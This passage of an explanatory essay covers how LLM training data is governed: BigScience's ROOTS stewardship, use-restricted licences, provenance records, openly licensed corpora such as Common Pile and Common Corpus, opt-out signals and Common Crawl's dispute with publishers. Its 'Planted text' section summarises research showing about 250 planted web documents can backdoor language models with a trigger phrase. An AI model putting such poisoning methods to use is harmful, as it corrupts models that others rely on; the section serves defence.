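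Suppose a newspaper gives its archive to a national library under a contract that allows only research use. The contract may also entitle the newspaper to any cleaned-up version the library makes. If a laboratory later wants to train a model on the archive, the library must include the research-only condition in its contract with the laboratory, along with any conditions of its own. Jernite and colleagues call this contractual flow-down.

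The Data Stewardship Organization wouldn't sign either contract, but it would offer a template to providers that can't afford lawyers. It would also classify licences so that a library with text from fifty providers could work out which conditions applied to the combined collection.

People who found their private information or copyrighted work in one of the network's collections, without having agreed to its inclusion, could also ask the host to delete it. But deleting the host's copy achieves little if many laboratories have their own copies. Jernite and colleagues would therefore forbid modelers from passing the data on, and might require them to download a fresh version after a set period, so that text the host had deleted would disappear from the laboratories' copies too.

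BookCorpus shows what can happen without such rules. Its creators collected books without asking the authors. Google used it to train BERT, an influential language model, and the creators eventually took the dataset down. By then it was so useful that other people built and published replacements.

The main objection to controlling copies is that researchers need exactly the same data to repeat an experiment, and a corpus that changes with every removal request makes that harder. Jernite and colleagues accept that reproducibility conflicts with honoring removal requests. Their system also can't do much about models that already exist. BigScience published BLOOM's parameters, so deleting a page from ROOTS today would not change the copies of BLOOM that people have downloaded.

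BigScience never fully set up the organisation because, according to Le Scao and colleagues, there wasn't enough time between the start of the project and the start of training. It did adopt parts of the plan, such as seeking permission from some providers and keeping the sources separate until late in the process so that it could respect each one's conditions. But Piktus and colleagues say this partial arrangement lasted only as long as the workshop.

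Money would have been another obstacle. The values Jernite and colleagues listed included a right for people to share in the financial benefits from their language and data. BigScience had no way to pay its own contributors, let alone the people who wrote the text.

### A corpus behind a gate

These commitments limited what BigScience could publish. After considering licences, privacy and its agreements with providers, it could distribute 223 of the 498 datasets in ROOTS. That is 45% of the datasets, but not necessarily 45% of the text, because they varied enormously in size. Anyone who wanted access first had to commit to the project's ethical charter, and researchers who needed the rest could apply to join the group working on it.

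For everyone else, Piktus and colleagues built a search engine that covered all of ROOTS. Its standard search showed passages of at most 128 words, which made it impractical to reconstruct the corpus. The engine also hid personal information that its rules could detect, which was necessary because the stored copy of OSCAR still contained unredacted text. The index for the standard search took up about 2.5 terabytes, more than the corpus itself.

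The tool let researchers check claims about BLOOM that would otherwise have been guesses. One researcher used it to discover that XNLI, a popular language-understanding test, was unsuitable for evaluating BLOOM because the training data contained material from the test. Piktus and colleagues found Danish and Ukrainian text in the corpus, although neither language was on the official list. They also found that BLOOM could complete Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech, which appeared at least 47 times in the corpus, but not a lesser-known Macbeth passage that appeared at least seven times.

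The ROOTS search tool was less useful to people who wanted their text removed. They could find a passage and flag it with an explanation, but the flags were mainly for future research, and the arrangements for governing the data had already ended. Passages were also harder to trace than BigScience had planned. Laurençon and colleagues had intended every document to include enough information to identify its source, but Piktus and colleagues found web addresses only for the pseudo-crawled sites.

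BigScience was at least open about its mistakes. For example, Laurençon and colleagues reported in their paper that a bug had limited the code from GitHub to programs under the GPL family of licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Without that disclosure, an outsider might have taken the restriction for a deliberate policy on copyright.

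### What later projects took from it

BigScience led directly to several other projects. Akiki and colleagues mention BigCode, which builds models for programming; BigLAM, which works with libraries, archives and museums; and a consortium on speech and text funded by the European Commission. They also count at least 16 research papers besides those on BLOOM and ROOTS. BigScience published its filtering code and the limits that native speakers had chosen, so other developers could reuse both without access to the corpus.

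People who worked on BigScience may have carried some of its practices elsewhere. Staff from Common Crawl, EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI helped write the ROOTS paper, and all three organizations have produced important datasets. It is hard to tell how much these organizations took from BigScience, since many researchers were calling for better documentation at the time.

Other developers extended BLOOM, often to improve its language coverage. *BLOOM+1* (2022) describes adding eight languages that BLOOM lacked, including German, Russian and Korean, to versions with up to 7.1 billion parameters. *Extending the Pre-Training of BLOOM for Improved Support of Traditional Chinese* (2023) describes further training in Traditional Chinese, because ROOTS had about 340 times as much text in Simplified Chinese. In both cases, developers could work on languages that BigScience had neglected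 without training a large model from scratch.

ROOTS itself seems to have had less influence on later training data. The recent projects discussed earlier, such as CuraWeb and Soofi S, mostly relied on other data. Those are only a few examples, but developers have good reasons to choose something else. ROOTS contains about 341 billion tokens, less than 6% of what Ettinger and colleagues used to pretrain Olmo 3. Much of it is also difficult to get, whereas developers can use FineWeb, which also came from Hugging Face, without applying to anyone.

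Restricting copies of the corpus helps protect the people in the data, but it also makes other developers less likely to train on it. This is a serious problem for the idea that a careful public corpus can set standards by example.

### What the licence achieved

BLOOM's licence was easier to copy, since another developer could adopt similar terms without using any of BigScience's data. It is one of the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), which let people use a model for free but forbid certain harmful uses. BLOOM's has 13 such restrictions, which also apply to models made by retraining BLOOM or by training another model on its outputs. The source code has an ordinary open-source licence without these restrictions.

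Similar conditions soon became common. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) examined licences in more than 170,000 model repositories and found growing use of such conditions but no single standard. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) listed well-known models with use restrictions, including Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, DeepSeek, and BigCode's StarCoder. The wording of the restrictions varied because organisations had added, removed and rewritten clauses.

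BLOOM was an early and prominent example of a model released with use restrictions, but it wasn't the first. Meta and Google also had their own legal reasons to restrict how people used their models. BLOOM's influence is clearest in StarCoder, which came from BigScience's direct successor.

Copying the restrictions is also much easier than making people follow them. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licences across 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. When developers built a model into an application, 35.5% of the time they dropped restrictive clauses by releasing the application under more permissive terms. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that developers who adapted someone else's model on Hugging Face and changed the licence also tended to replace restrictive terms with more open ones. It concluded that pressure towards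 openness outweighed the fear of legal action.

Neither study shows how often people used BLOOM for something its licence forbade. But a restriction that disappears when someone adapts the model can't do much to discourage the next user. To enforce the licence, someone would also have to notice a violation and sue the offender, and BigScience, which was not a legal entity, was poorly placed to do either.

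## Provenance: tracing sources and checking licences

In ROOTS, only the pseudo-crawled pages came with web addresses. Without an address, it is hard to check a document's licence or trace a harmful passage to its website. Several later projects have tracked provenance more carefully, partly because of copyright lawsuits.

### What a provenance record should contain

Besides a document's source address, licence and processing history, a full provenance record gives the date of collection and the evidence for the licence.

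*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a corpus of 294,369 Polish documents from before 1918, comes with a datasheet for the whole collection and a table listing each document's provider, year, place and the basis of its rights. The basis matters because "public domain" is a legal conclusion whose reasoning someone may later need to check.

Processing history can matter just as much. Common Corpus, a large multilingual collection, contains many old books and newspapers that libraries scanned and converted to text with error-prone software. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) explain in *Common Corpus* that the team corrected errors with a language model built on Meta's Llama 3. On badly damaged pages, this model sometimes rewrites the text instead of just correcting it. Each document's record includes its licence, date, title and creator, but the published list of fields has none for this kind of change.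 Someone who finds a strange sentence in an 1870 newspaper may therefore be unable to tell from the record whether a journalist or a model wrote it.

### How a licence can be wrong

A dataset's licence sometimes covers only the collection, because the people who compile it can have rights in their selection and arrangement without owning any of the texts. Dolma and FineWeb both use the ODC-By licence, which applies to the collection and does not change who holds the copyright in each web page. Baack, Biderman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training*, report that many people nevertheless believe Dolma's contents are openly licensed.

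Licence laundering happens when someone attaches a licence to work they don't own. For example, a fan might copy song lyrics onto a wiki whose pages all carry a Creative Commons licence. The licence looks valid, but the fan had no right to grant it. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) excludes wikis of lyrics and transcripts from its corpus for this reason.

Software is bad at checking licences. It can easily find a Creative Commons notice on a web page, but the notice may apply only to a photograph in an otherwise copyrighted article. It also misses many valid licences because websites often show them as images. Some notices contradict themselves, such as "All rights reserved / CC-BY". Kandpal and colleagues searched 52 Common Crawl archives for Creative Commons notices, then checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand and kept only 537. Even correct licences can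 clash when a project combines sources, as they do in some African-language corpora.

Careful checking also leaves out text that is free to use. According to Baack and colleagues, the New York Public Library estimates that about 480,000 books published between 1929 and 1989 are in the US public domain because nobody renewed their copyright, but they have not yet been identified.

### Common Pile and Common Corpus

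Common Pile and Common Corpus are the two largest attempts to build a training corpus entirely from public-domain and openly licensed text. EleutherAI built Common Pile with universities and other partners. Pleias, a Paris company, built Common Corpus with support from the French Ministry of Culture and computing time on Jean Zay, the public supercomputer that BigScience used. In its paper, each team describes its corpus as the largest of its kind.

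| | Common Pile v0.1 | Common Corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 7.6 terabytes, or 1.8 after filtering | About 2 trillion tokens in 517 million documents |
| Languages | Mostly English | 48% English, 14% French, and many others |
| Sources | 30, including code, patents, research papers, wikis and court decisions | Six collections: culture, government, code, science, web and Wikidata |
| Scientific papers | Rejected the OpenAlex catalogue | 192 billion tokens found through OpenAlex |
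| YouTube transcripts | 1.1 million videos from about 2,000 hand-picked channels | 2.1 million videos labelled CC BY |

The two projects accept much the same licences. Both take public-domain text, permissively licensed code, and works under Creative Commons licences that allow any use, including commercial use, but they disagree about whose licence labels to trust.

Common Pile's developers admitted a source only if they were confident that the copyright holder had supplied the licence. They rejected OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scientific papers, because its licence information is known to contain errors. They also rejected Pleias's collection of YouTube transcripts and chose channels themselves. Common Corpus accepted both, and papers found through OpenAlex make up about two thirds of its science collection and nearly a tenth of the whole corpus. Neither paper estimates how many of these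 licence labels are wrong, so it is hard to say how much Common Pile's stricter rule achieved.

Common Corpus is stricter than Common Pile about old books. For authors from outside the US, it requires that the author died at least 70 years ago, and its developers looked up dates of death in Wikidata. If they couldn't identify the author, they took only works from before 1884. Common Pile mostly follows American law, under which any book published before 1929 was in the public domain when Common Pile's developers collected the data. For example, a book published in 1925 by a British novelist who died in 1960 stays under copyright in Britain until the end of 2030. Common Corpus would leave it out, but Common Pile could include it.

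The teams also disagree about how complete Common Corpus's licence records are. Kandpal and colleagues say that it doesn't have full licence information for every document, while Langlais and colleagues say they provide the licence and source address for "the vast majority". Kandpal and colleagues admit that their own corpus probably contains some mislabelled text too, and that some owners may have changed their licences since the team gathered most of the data in late 2024.

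### What the standard costs

Developers are unlikely to adopt a standard that makes their models much worse. To measure any loss in performance, Kandpal and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models, both called Comma, on Common Pile. They compared these with models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens of unlicensed text. The scores below are averages over 11 tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding.

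| Model | Training tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| **Comma v0.1-1T** | 1 trillion | 54.7 |
| Llama 1 | 1 trillion | 53.4 |
| MPT | 1 trillion | 54.3 |
| OpenLLaMA | 1 trillion | 54.5 |
| **Comma v0.1-2T** | 2 trillion | 57.4 |
| OLMo Twin | 2 trillion | 51.6 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 55.8 |
| DeepSeekLLM | 2 trillion | 58.8 |
| Qwen3 (8 billion parameters) | 36 trillion | 71.3 |

At equal size and training length, the licensing standard seems to have lowered average scores very little, though some individual scores differed widely. The smaller Comma run beat Llama 1 on a coding test, 36.5 to 19.9, but trailed it 62.6 to 76.2 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that Common Pile has too few personal blogs, tutorials, and pages about hobbies and sport, which people rarely publish under an open licence.

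The comparison also somewhat favours Comma, because the other 7-billion-parameter models date from 2023 and 2024 and web corpora have improved since. A smaller experiment gives a better idea of the gap. Kandpal and colleagues trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each of eight datasets or dataset variants. Averaging the seven published test scores gives 42.4 for FineWeb, 39.4 for OSCAR, 39.2 for Common Pile's filtered training set, 38.0 for the Pile and 35.7 for Common Corpus. (The paper's own averages are one to two points higher, in the same order.) Common Corpus was at a disadvantage because the tests were in English and about half of its text isn't.

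Quantity is a bigger problem than quality. Common Pile's filtered text comes to roughly 460 billion tokens by the paper's conversion from bytes, less than a tenth of what Ettinger and colleagues used to pretrain Olmo 3. Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat most sources to reach 1 trillion tokens, and they repeated some up to 16 times for the model trained on 2 trillion. Qwen3 scored much higher after training on 36 trillion tokens, although its training methods were also newer. The supply of open text is at least growing, since about half of Common Pile dates from 2020 or later.

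Pleias trained two small models on Common Corpus, with 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters. On a test of grammar in many languages, the larger one scored 0.797, almost level with Google's Gemma 3 1B at 0.799. It scored 0.526 on a test of story understanding, against Gemma's 0.594, and 0.541 on a test of cause and effect, against Gemma's 0.593. Both of these tests offer two possible answers, so guessing would score about 0.5. A small model can therefore learn grammar from Common Corpus, but these results are weak evidence that it can learn much reasoning.

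### Three tiers of openness

In June 2024, Mozilla and EleutherAI brought together 30 people who build or study open datasets. The paper that followed, by Baack and colleagues, sorts datasets into three tiers, each of which includes the requirements of the one before:

1. **Replicable:** the developers disclose their sources and methods well enough for someone else to build a similar dataset. An example is mC4, a multilingual version of C4.
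2. **Open access:** anyone can also download the dataset, but its developers make no claim that they have complied with the licences of its contents. The Pile, Dolma and FineWeb are in this tier.
3. **Openly licensed:** anyone may also use, change and share the contents for any purpose. Common Pile and Common Corpus are the examples.

People from both Common Pile and Common Corpus helped write the paper, so it isn't surprising that it ranks their datasets highest. The distinctions are still useful. Droste and colleagues say that Soofi S, the German-English model built largely on NVIDIA's data, meets the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. But most of its web text comes from ordinary copyrighted pages, so its training data wouldn't qualify for the third tier.

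Data in the third tier is also less likely to disappear. Langlais and colleagues list several datasets and models that their makers or hosts withdrew after copyright complaints, including Books3, a collection of books that many developers had used, and GEITje, a Dutch language model.

There are some signs that other developers are copying the openly licensed approach. Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues (2025), in *The German Commons*, describe 154.56 billion tokens of German text from 41 sources, chosen from providers whose licences they could verify. Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, added 36 billion tokens of Dutch text that no other training corpus contained. For English, code, German and Danish, they reused existing collections, including Pleias's Common Corpus. They shared Pleias's aims but were evidently unwilling to rely entirely on its work, and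 did further checks of their own on the collections they reused.

Both are research projects that were already committed to open data. A large company with its own crawler and lawyers would have to give up most of its training data to switch to openly licensed text.

### A registry of open works

Projects repeat much of this checking because each has to establish the rights to the same books and articles. A shared registry could spare them this repetition. CommonsDB, a pilot that the EU helped to fund, aimed to register 5 million public-domain and openly licensed works in 18 months. It had registered almost 6.5 million by September 2026, according to Common Crawl's *CommonsDB, ISCC, Spaghetti, and Meatballs*.

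The registry identifies each work by an ISCC, an international standard code that anyone with a copy of the file can compute. The code depends only on the file's contents, so it still works when the file is renamed or its web address changes. One part of the code changes completely if a single character is altered, while other parts change only slightly after a small edit. For text, those other parts rely on MinHash, the method developers use to find near-copies.

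Suppose a national library scans a novel from 1870, computes its code and registers a declaration that the novel is in the public domain. The library signs the declaration with a cryptographic key linked to its web domain, and the registry adds the time. A developer who finds the novel on an unrelated website, with no licence attached, can compute the code and look up the library's declaration. Members of the public can do the same with the CommonsDB Explorer. It shows who made each declaration, according to Open Future's *CommonsDB Explorer goes live at GLAM Wiki*.

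The signature proves who made a declaration, but the declaration could still be wrong. CommonsDB therefore can't prevent licence laundering, but it makes the culprit easier to identify, and developers can choose whose declarations to trust, such as only those from national libraries. CommonsDB is also small, with about one-eightieth as many works as Common Corpus has documents, although the two aren't quite comparable.

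A code derived from the work itself could also link registries run by different organisations. Europe's copyright databases currently have no common identifier. In May 2026 the EU's intellectual property office recommended linking them while leaving each provider in charge of its own records.

### Searching the training data

Most of these projects treat provenance mainly as a legal concern, but provenance records are also useful for safety. A developer that finds a harmful document and knows its source can check everything else from that source. However, finding the document is difficult in a corpus of several trillion tokens.

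A full-text index lists, for every word, the documents that contain it and its position in each. A search for a phrase then only has to read a few of these lists instead of the entire corpus. In *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) indexed 1.5 terabytes of French, German, Italian and Swiss German web text from FineWeb-2, the multilingual version of FineWeb. Every search took less than two seconds, and the index included source addresses.

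Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, then did this for Apertus, a Swiss model whose developers also honour opt-outs. The researchers indexed 8.6 trillion of its 15.2 trillion training tokens, nearly twice as many as in the largest previous index of this kind. This took less than 0.1% of the computing power used to train Apertus, so the computing power required is a poor excuse for a large developer not to index its data.

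The team searched for slurs and obscenities in several languages and for 17 chemicals named in a book about chemical weapons. The chemical names produced nearly 3 million hits in English, but most were for common substances such as glycerine and nitric acid, which rarely have anything to do with weapons. The lists of offensive words mostly turned up ordinary uses of terms like "sexual" and "dying". A developer who deleted every match would lose harmless text, as Google did with C4. Some rare terms closely tied to chemical weapons also appeared in substantial numbers in other languages, where an English-only filter would have missed them.

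Altemir Mariñas and colleagues argue that analysing and curating training data is the only reliable way to make models safe, because people can remove the safety training from an open-weight model. Their own results are less clear-cut, since Apertus did well on tests of toxic output despite the many offensive words in its training data. Counting words in a corpus is evidently a poor way to predict how a model will behave.

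An index can also help researchers trace a model's output, by letting them search the training data for the words of a suspicious paragraph and look up their source. That works for copied text, but a model's answer usually draws on many documents without quoting any of them. Researchers have tried to identify the most important ones with influence functions, which estimate how an output would change if a particular document had counted for more or less in training. *Under the Influence* (2026) tests this method on models trained on part of Common Corpus, chosen because unclear licences make it hard to share web data with other researchers. Kandpal and colleagues regard tracing outputs to training data as an unsolved problem, which also means that a model can't reliably give its sources the credit that many open licences require.

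### Planted text

In the examples so far, harmful text got into the corpus by accident. Someone can also put it there deliberately, which is called data poisoning. An attacker publishes pages in the hope that a crawler will collect them and that a model trained on them will learn some hidden behaviour.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 planted documents were enough to affect every model they trained. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the planted text made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models very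 hard to poison.

The models in these experiments produced gibberish when given a particular phrase, which is fairly harmless. The number of planted documents also mattered more than their percentage when the researchers trained an existing model to answer harmful requests, but this was during fine-tuning (further training on a much smaller dataset). Continued training on clean text weakened the effect somewhat. It is unclear whether the same small number would work on today's largest models or for more complicated behaviour.

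The finding still means that a dataset's filters need to limit the absolute number of planted documents, not just their share of the text. The earlier formula for exposure measures only the share of harmful text, by which 250 documents are negligible. If an attacker published 25,000 pages and a filter caught 99% of them, the remaining 250 could be enough.

Checking a random sample would probably miss a small number of planted documents. Suppose a corpus of 1 billion documents contains 250 planted ones. A random sample of 1 million would have about a 22% chance of including even one. A full index covers every document, but the developer has to know what to search for. Provenance records are most useful after somebody finds the first planted page, because its source address and collection date can lead to the others.

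Licence checks offer little protection against planted text. Attackers own the copyright in whatever they write, so they can validly release it under an open licence. Old library books are difficult to tamper with, but about 41% of Comma's main training mix came from Wikimedia sites, Stack Exchange, GitHub discussions and public code, which all accept public contributions. Moderators and quality filters would catch some planted text.

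### Dangerous text with a clean licence

Open licences are common in science because many funders require them. As a result, research papers make up an unusually large part of Common Pile. One collection of papers accounts for 27% of Comma's main training mix, and Comma was strongest on tests of scientific knowledge and coding. Research papers also contain some of the knowledge that worries safety researchers, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Choosing openly licensed text could therefore expose a model to more of this knowledge, although nobody seems to have measured this for Comma.

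Both projects filtered their text. Common Pile's developers removed toxic passages from many sources, along with email addresses and phone numbers. Pleias built a classifier to find the racism and other abuse in old books and newspapers, which are often in the public domain because of their age. But neither paper describes a filter for dangerous technical knowledge, and Common Pile's developers didn't apply their toxicity filter to research papers or patents. Doing so would probably have made little difference, since a paper about a toxin needn't contain abusive language.

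Good records do allow a cruder solution. The main collection of papers in Common Pile labels each paper by field of study, so a developer could remove all the biology papers in one step. That would discard about 1.5 million papers, nearly all of them presumably harmless. To remove only the dangerous ones, a developer has to examine the text.

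## Consent on the open web: opt-outs and Common Crawl

Openly licensed text comes with permission to reuse it, but most web pages have no such license, and nobody has asked their owners whether AI developers may train on them. Owners can opt out, but crawlers assume permission if they don't. Common Crawl and most of the large AI companies work this way, so it matters a lot whether an opt-out reaches the people who build the models.

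### How a website refuses

The main tool is robots.txt, which dates from the 1990s. The file contains groups of rules, each addressed to a crawler by name. This group tells Common Crawl's crawler to stay away from an entire site:

```
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
```

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked the million most visited websites in September 2025. Of these, 10.6% completely blocked GPTBot, the crawler OpenAI uses to collect training data, and 9.5% blocked CCBot, while 4.0% blocked Google's search crawler. Blocking was more common among popular sites, and a quarter of the top thousand blocked GPTBot.

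Obeying robots.txt is voluntary, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two studies in which crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl did obey it. The bigger weakness is that its rules cover who fetches a page but not who later uses it. If a newspaper blocks OpenAI's GPTBot but not Common Crawl's CCBot, OpenAI can still download its articles from Common Crawl. A site may also block GPTBot but allow ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when someone asks the chatbot about them. If OpenAI then trained on that conversation, the page's text could still end up in the training data.

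Many website owners also refuse consent in their terms of service, which are written for people and which crawlers don't check and can't easily interpret. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite Longpre and colleagues' study of C4, Google's 2019 corpus, which found that terms of service restricted 45% of the corpus, whereas robots.txt restricted only 5%.

An apparent opt-out can also be a mistake. Many sites use a content delivery network, a company that delivers their pages to visitors. According to *Common Crawl Published A Manual For Being Visible To AI* (Mohanadasan, 2026), these networks may block CCBot without telling the site's owner. Some apparent refusals may therefore come from owners who would have been happy to be in the archive.

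Publishers who don't trust crawlers to follow opt-outs can put up a paywall or block traffic from particular internet addresses. The *IAB AI-CONTROL Workshop Report* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) lists both among the methods already in use. Both take more effort than a text file, and a paywall also keeps out human readers.

### A shared signal for AI training

A rule about use would solve some of these problems. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, began work on one almost two years ago, as Cooper (2026) explains in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*. Its working group split the job into a vocabulary for describing uses and a way of attaching those descriptions to web pages. *AI Preference Attachment* (IETF, 2025), the proposal for attaching them, would add a new kind of line called Content-Usage to robots.txt. The existing lines would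 still control fetching, and the new one would state how the owner wanted people to use the page afterwards.

This went slowly. By August 2026 the attachment draft had lapsed and nobody had deployed it, according to Lumar's *AIPREF Content-Usage* (2026).

On 30 October 2026, Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a simpler proposal, and several large companies announced that they would support it. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, reproduces an example from the draft:

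```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

These lines opt the site out of training for everything except the press kit. The first line names a crawler that doesn't exist. Kelley's format has a practical advantage because it uses only familiar types of line, and Google's software ignores lines in robots.txt that it doesn't recognise. A rule for all crawlers doesn't count as opting out of training, so every site that wants to opt out has to add the new group of lines.

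TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* sets out what each company has promised:

| Company | Start | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Has begun implementing it | Its engineer wrote the draft |
| OpenAI | No date | Covers "foundational generative AI training" |
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | Has a separate setting for using pages in AI answers |
| Google | Aims for 2027 | By default, also applies the refusal to some Gemini answers |
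| Meta | No commitment | Called the signal "an important step" |

Unless a site gives separate instructions, Google will treat the signal as a block on Google-Extended, its existing control for AI uses. That control also covers pages that Gemini looks up to support its answers, so a publisher that only wanted to keep its pages out of training could lose citations and visitors.

OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* makes clear that the signal is voluntary, and the draft has no formal standing at the IETF. The signal still allows crawlers to fetch the pages and doesn't apply to anything they have already collected.

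A signal about how a page may be used could work better than a block on crawling when developers get the page from an archive. Common Crawl's releases include the robots.txt files that its crawler, CCBot, found, with dates. A developer could check whether a site had refused training when CCBot visited, even if the developer had never visited the site. This would help only if developers honoured refusals for text they get from others as well as for text they crawl themselves.

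### Old archives and the opt-out registry

Suppose a newspaper has been online since 2010 and blocked CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, in August 2023. Common Crawl's later crawls leave the newspaper out, but anyone can still download the earlier ones, which contain its articles. Corpora that other people made from those earlier crawls contain the articles too.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled pages from FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that a classifier rated most educational. More than 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from websites that were blocking Common Crawl from those pages by August 2025.

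In September 2025 Common Crawl began publishing an opt-out registry, a list of everyone who had sent it a legal request to be left out. Common Crawl (2025) explained that many users of its data didn't know about these requests. Developers can use the registry to remove a publisher's pages from any crawl, however old, which they can't do with robots.txt. But they have to know about the registry and decide to use it. Common Crawl described it as a way to alert users and didn't require them to act on it.

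### The dispute with publishers

According to PPC Land (2026), The New York Times asked Common Crawl to remove its articles in July 2023, and the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents rights-holders, began making similar requests a year later. In December 2024, Common Crawl's lawyer told the Alliance that about 50% of the content had been removed.

On 4 November 2025 The Atlantic published an investigation by Alex Reisner, *The Nonprofit Doing the AI Industry's Dirty Work*. Reisner reported that articles from The New York Times and the Danish publishers were still available, and that the archive's content files showed no sign of changes since 2016. He also accused Common Crawl of supplying paywalled articles to AI companies. According to PPC Land, some news sites send the full article to every visitor and rely on code in the browser to hide it from non-subscribers. CCBot doesn't run that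 code, so it saves the whole article.

Common Crawl replied the same day. Skrenta, its executive director, denied lying to publishers. He also denied that CCBot goes behind paywalls, saying it never logs in or uses methods designed to evade restrictions. The two sides may agree about the facts. CCBot takes what the server sends, and whether that counts as getting around a paywall depends on whether a publisher who sends the whole text has restricted access to it.

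Skrenta's explanation of the removals is harder to accept. He wrote that the archive's files can't be edited after publication without breaking their integrity, so Common Crawl leaves the pages out of later crawls and hides them in its search tools. That may be good archival practice, but a publisher could search for its articles, find nothing, and wrongly conclude that they were gone. Skrenta answered that the tools weren't designed to confirm removals. It is also hard to see how Common Crawl could have removed half of the Danish content from files it couldn't edit, unless "removed" meant only that its tools no longer showed the pages.

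The next challenge came from the News/Media Alliance, the American trade body whose figures on Common Crawl's donors appeared earlier. It wrote to Common Crawl on 29 April 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reported that CNN, NBC and USA Today were among 20 publishers opting out. The demands in the News/Media Alliance's *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content* included:

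- removing a publisher's content from the archive on request
- banning the use of the archive for AI in the terms of use
- warning users, on the registry itself, that unauthorised use breaches those terms
- adding publishers' licensing contacts to the registry if they ask

According to PPC Land, the Alliance complained that the registry was one of 27 items at the bottom of Common Crawl's home page, and that some members had waited more than two and a half years for removals. The Alliance also argued that the clauses making AI developers cover Common Crawl's legal losses were a tacit admission that the use was unlawful. That argument is weak, because a small charity might reasonably want protection even from lawsuits it expected to win. A stronger point is that Common Crawl's terms let it remove any content at any time, for any reason.

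The Alliance got at least one thing it asked for. Tobitt reported that by June the registry listed more than 900 news websites under an entry from the Alliance.

That month a second trade body, Digital Content Next, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter demanding that it stop collecting and sharing members' protected content and remove what it had already collected. The trade body's lawyers were also considering whether Common Crawl had misled publishers. They said it had sometimes confirmed that it was complying, then claimed much later that technical costs had prevented it from doing so.

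Skrenta declined to comment on this letter. In *Q2 2026 Update* (Skrenta, 2026), posted to Common Crawl's forum that week, he didn't mention either dispute but wrote that Common Crawl was improving the registry and taking part in the IETF's work on preferences.

Common Crawl has continued to crawl the web. By November 2026, its website's menu linked to the registry as the "Opt-Out Ledger", among its resources for users, which at least made it easier to find.

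American newspapers have sued another intermediary, Brave Software, which makes a web browser and search engine. The case is on Tobitt's running list of AI lawsuits, and Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content* reports that the newspapers accuse Brave of selling scraped news to AI companies. A ruling against Brave would worry Common Crawl, although a court might treat Common Crawl differently because it gives its archive away.

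### Who should have to ask

Digital Content Next mainly argued that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime", so a crawler's owner should have to ask permission first. A publisher who has paid for an investigation shouldn't have to find every crawler and ask its owner to stop.

The slogan is right as a general description of United States law, since copying normally requires permission. But the law has exceptions, and OpenAI and Microsoft argue in their case with The New York Times that training is fair use. If they win, they won't need the permission Digital Content Next has in mind. The slogan is partly wrong in the European Union, where copyright law is an opt-out regime for text and data mining (analysing works by computer). The EU's 2019 copyright directive allows anyone with lawful access to copy works for this purpose unless the owner has expressly reserved that right.

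The fairness argument doesn't depend on either legal system. Opt-outs put the work on publishers, and opting out can also lose them readers. PPC Land mentions research in which publishers that blocked AI crawlers saw monthly visits fall by 23.1%, while AI systems cited them as much as before. Other differences between these publishers and the rest could explain some of the drop, but a publisher deciding whether to opt out can't be sure it won't lose readers.

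Common Crawl argues that a public archive has many uses besides training chatbots. In a submission to a British government consultation on copyright and AI, it listed machine translation, monitoring misinformation, tracking public health and responding to disasters. It also argues that society needs a shared record of the web, because otherwise only large institutions would have one. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's study is an example of research that needs such a record, as they could trace the spread of blocking since 2023 only because Common Crawl had kept old robots.txt files.

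Removing pages would also damage the archive for people whose work has nothing to do with AI. If newspapers' pages were removed, a historian studying their election coverage could no longer find it there.

The News/Media Alliance wants a ban on AI use of Common Crawl's archive, which would still allow other research. Common Crawl would struggle to enforce it because anyone can download the archive anonymously. The ban would also apply to universities and public projects that train models openly, and they would be more likely to obey it than a company that wants to hide its training data.

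Asking everyone for permission first is impossible for a crawl that reaches 41 million hosts. Asking news publishers is much more practical because trade bodies can represent hundreds of sites. Common Crawl could reasonably keep the opt-out for most of the web and ask organised publishers for permission, although it would probably lose many of them.

### What European law asks of model developers

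The EU's AI Act builds on this right to refuse by requiring anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market to have a policy for complying with copyright law, including a way to identify and respect opt-outs. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties but must still have this policy, so the requirement applies to public projects too.

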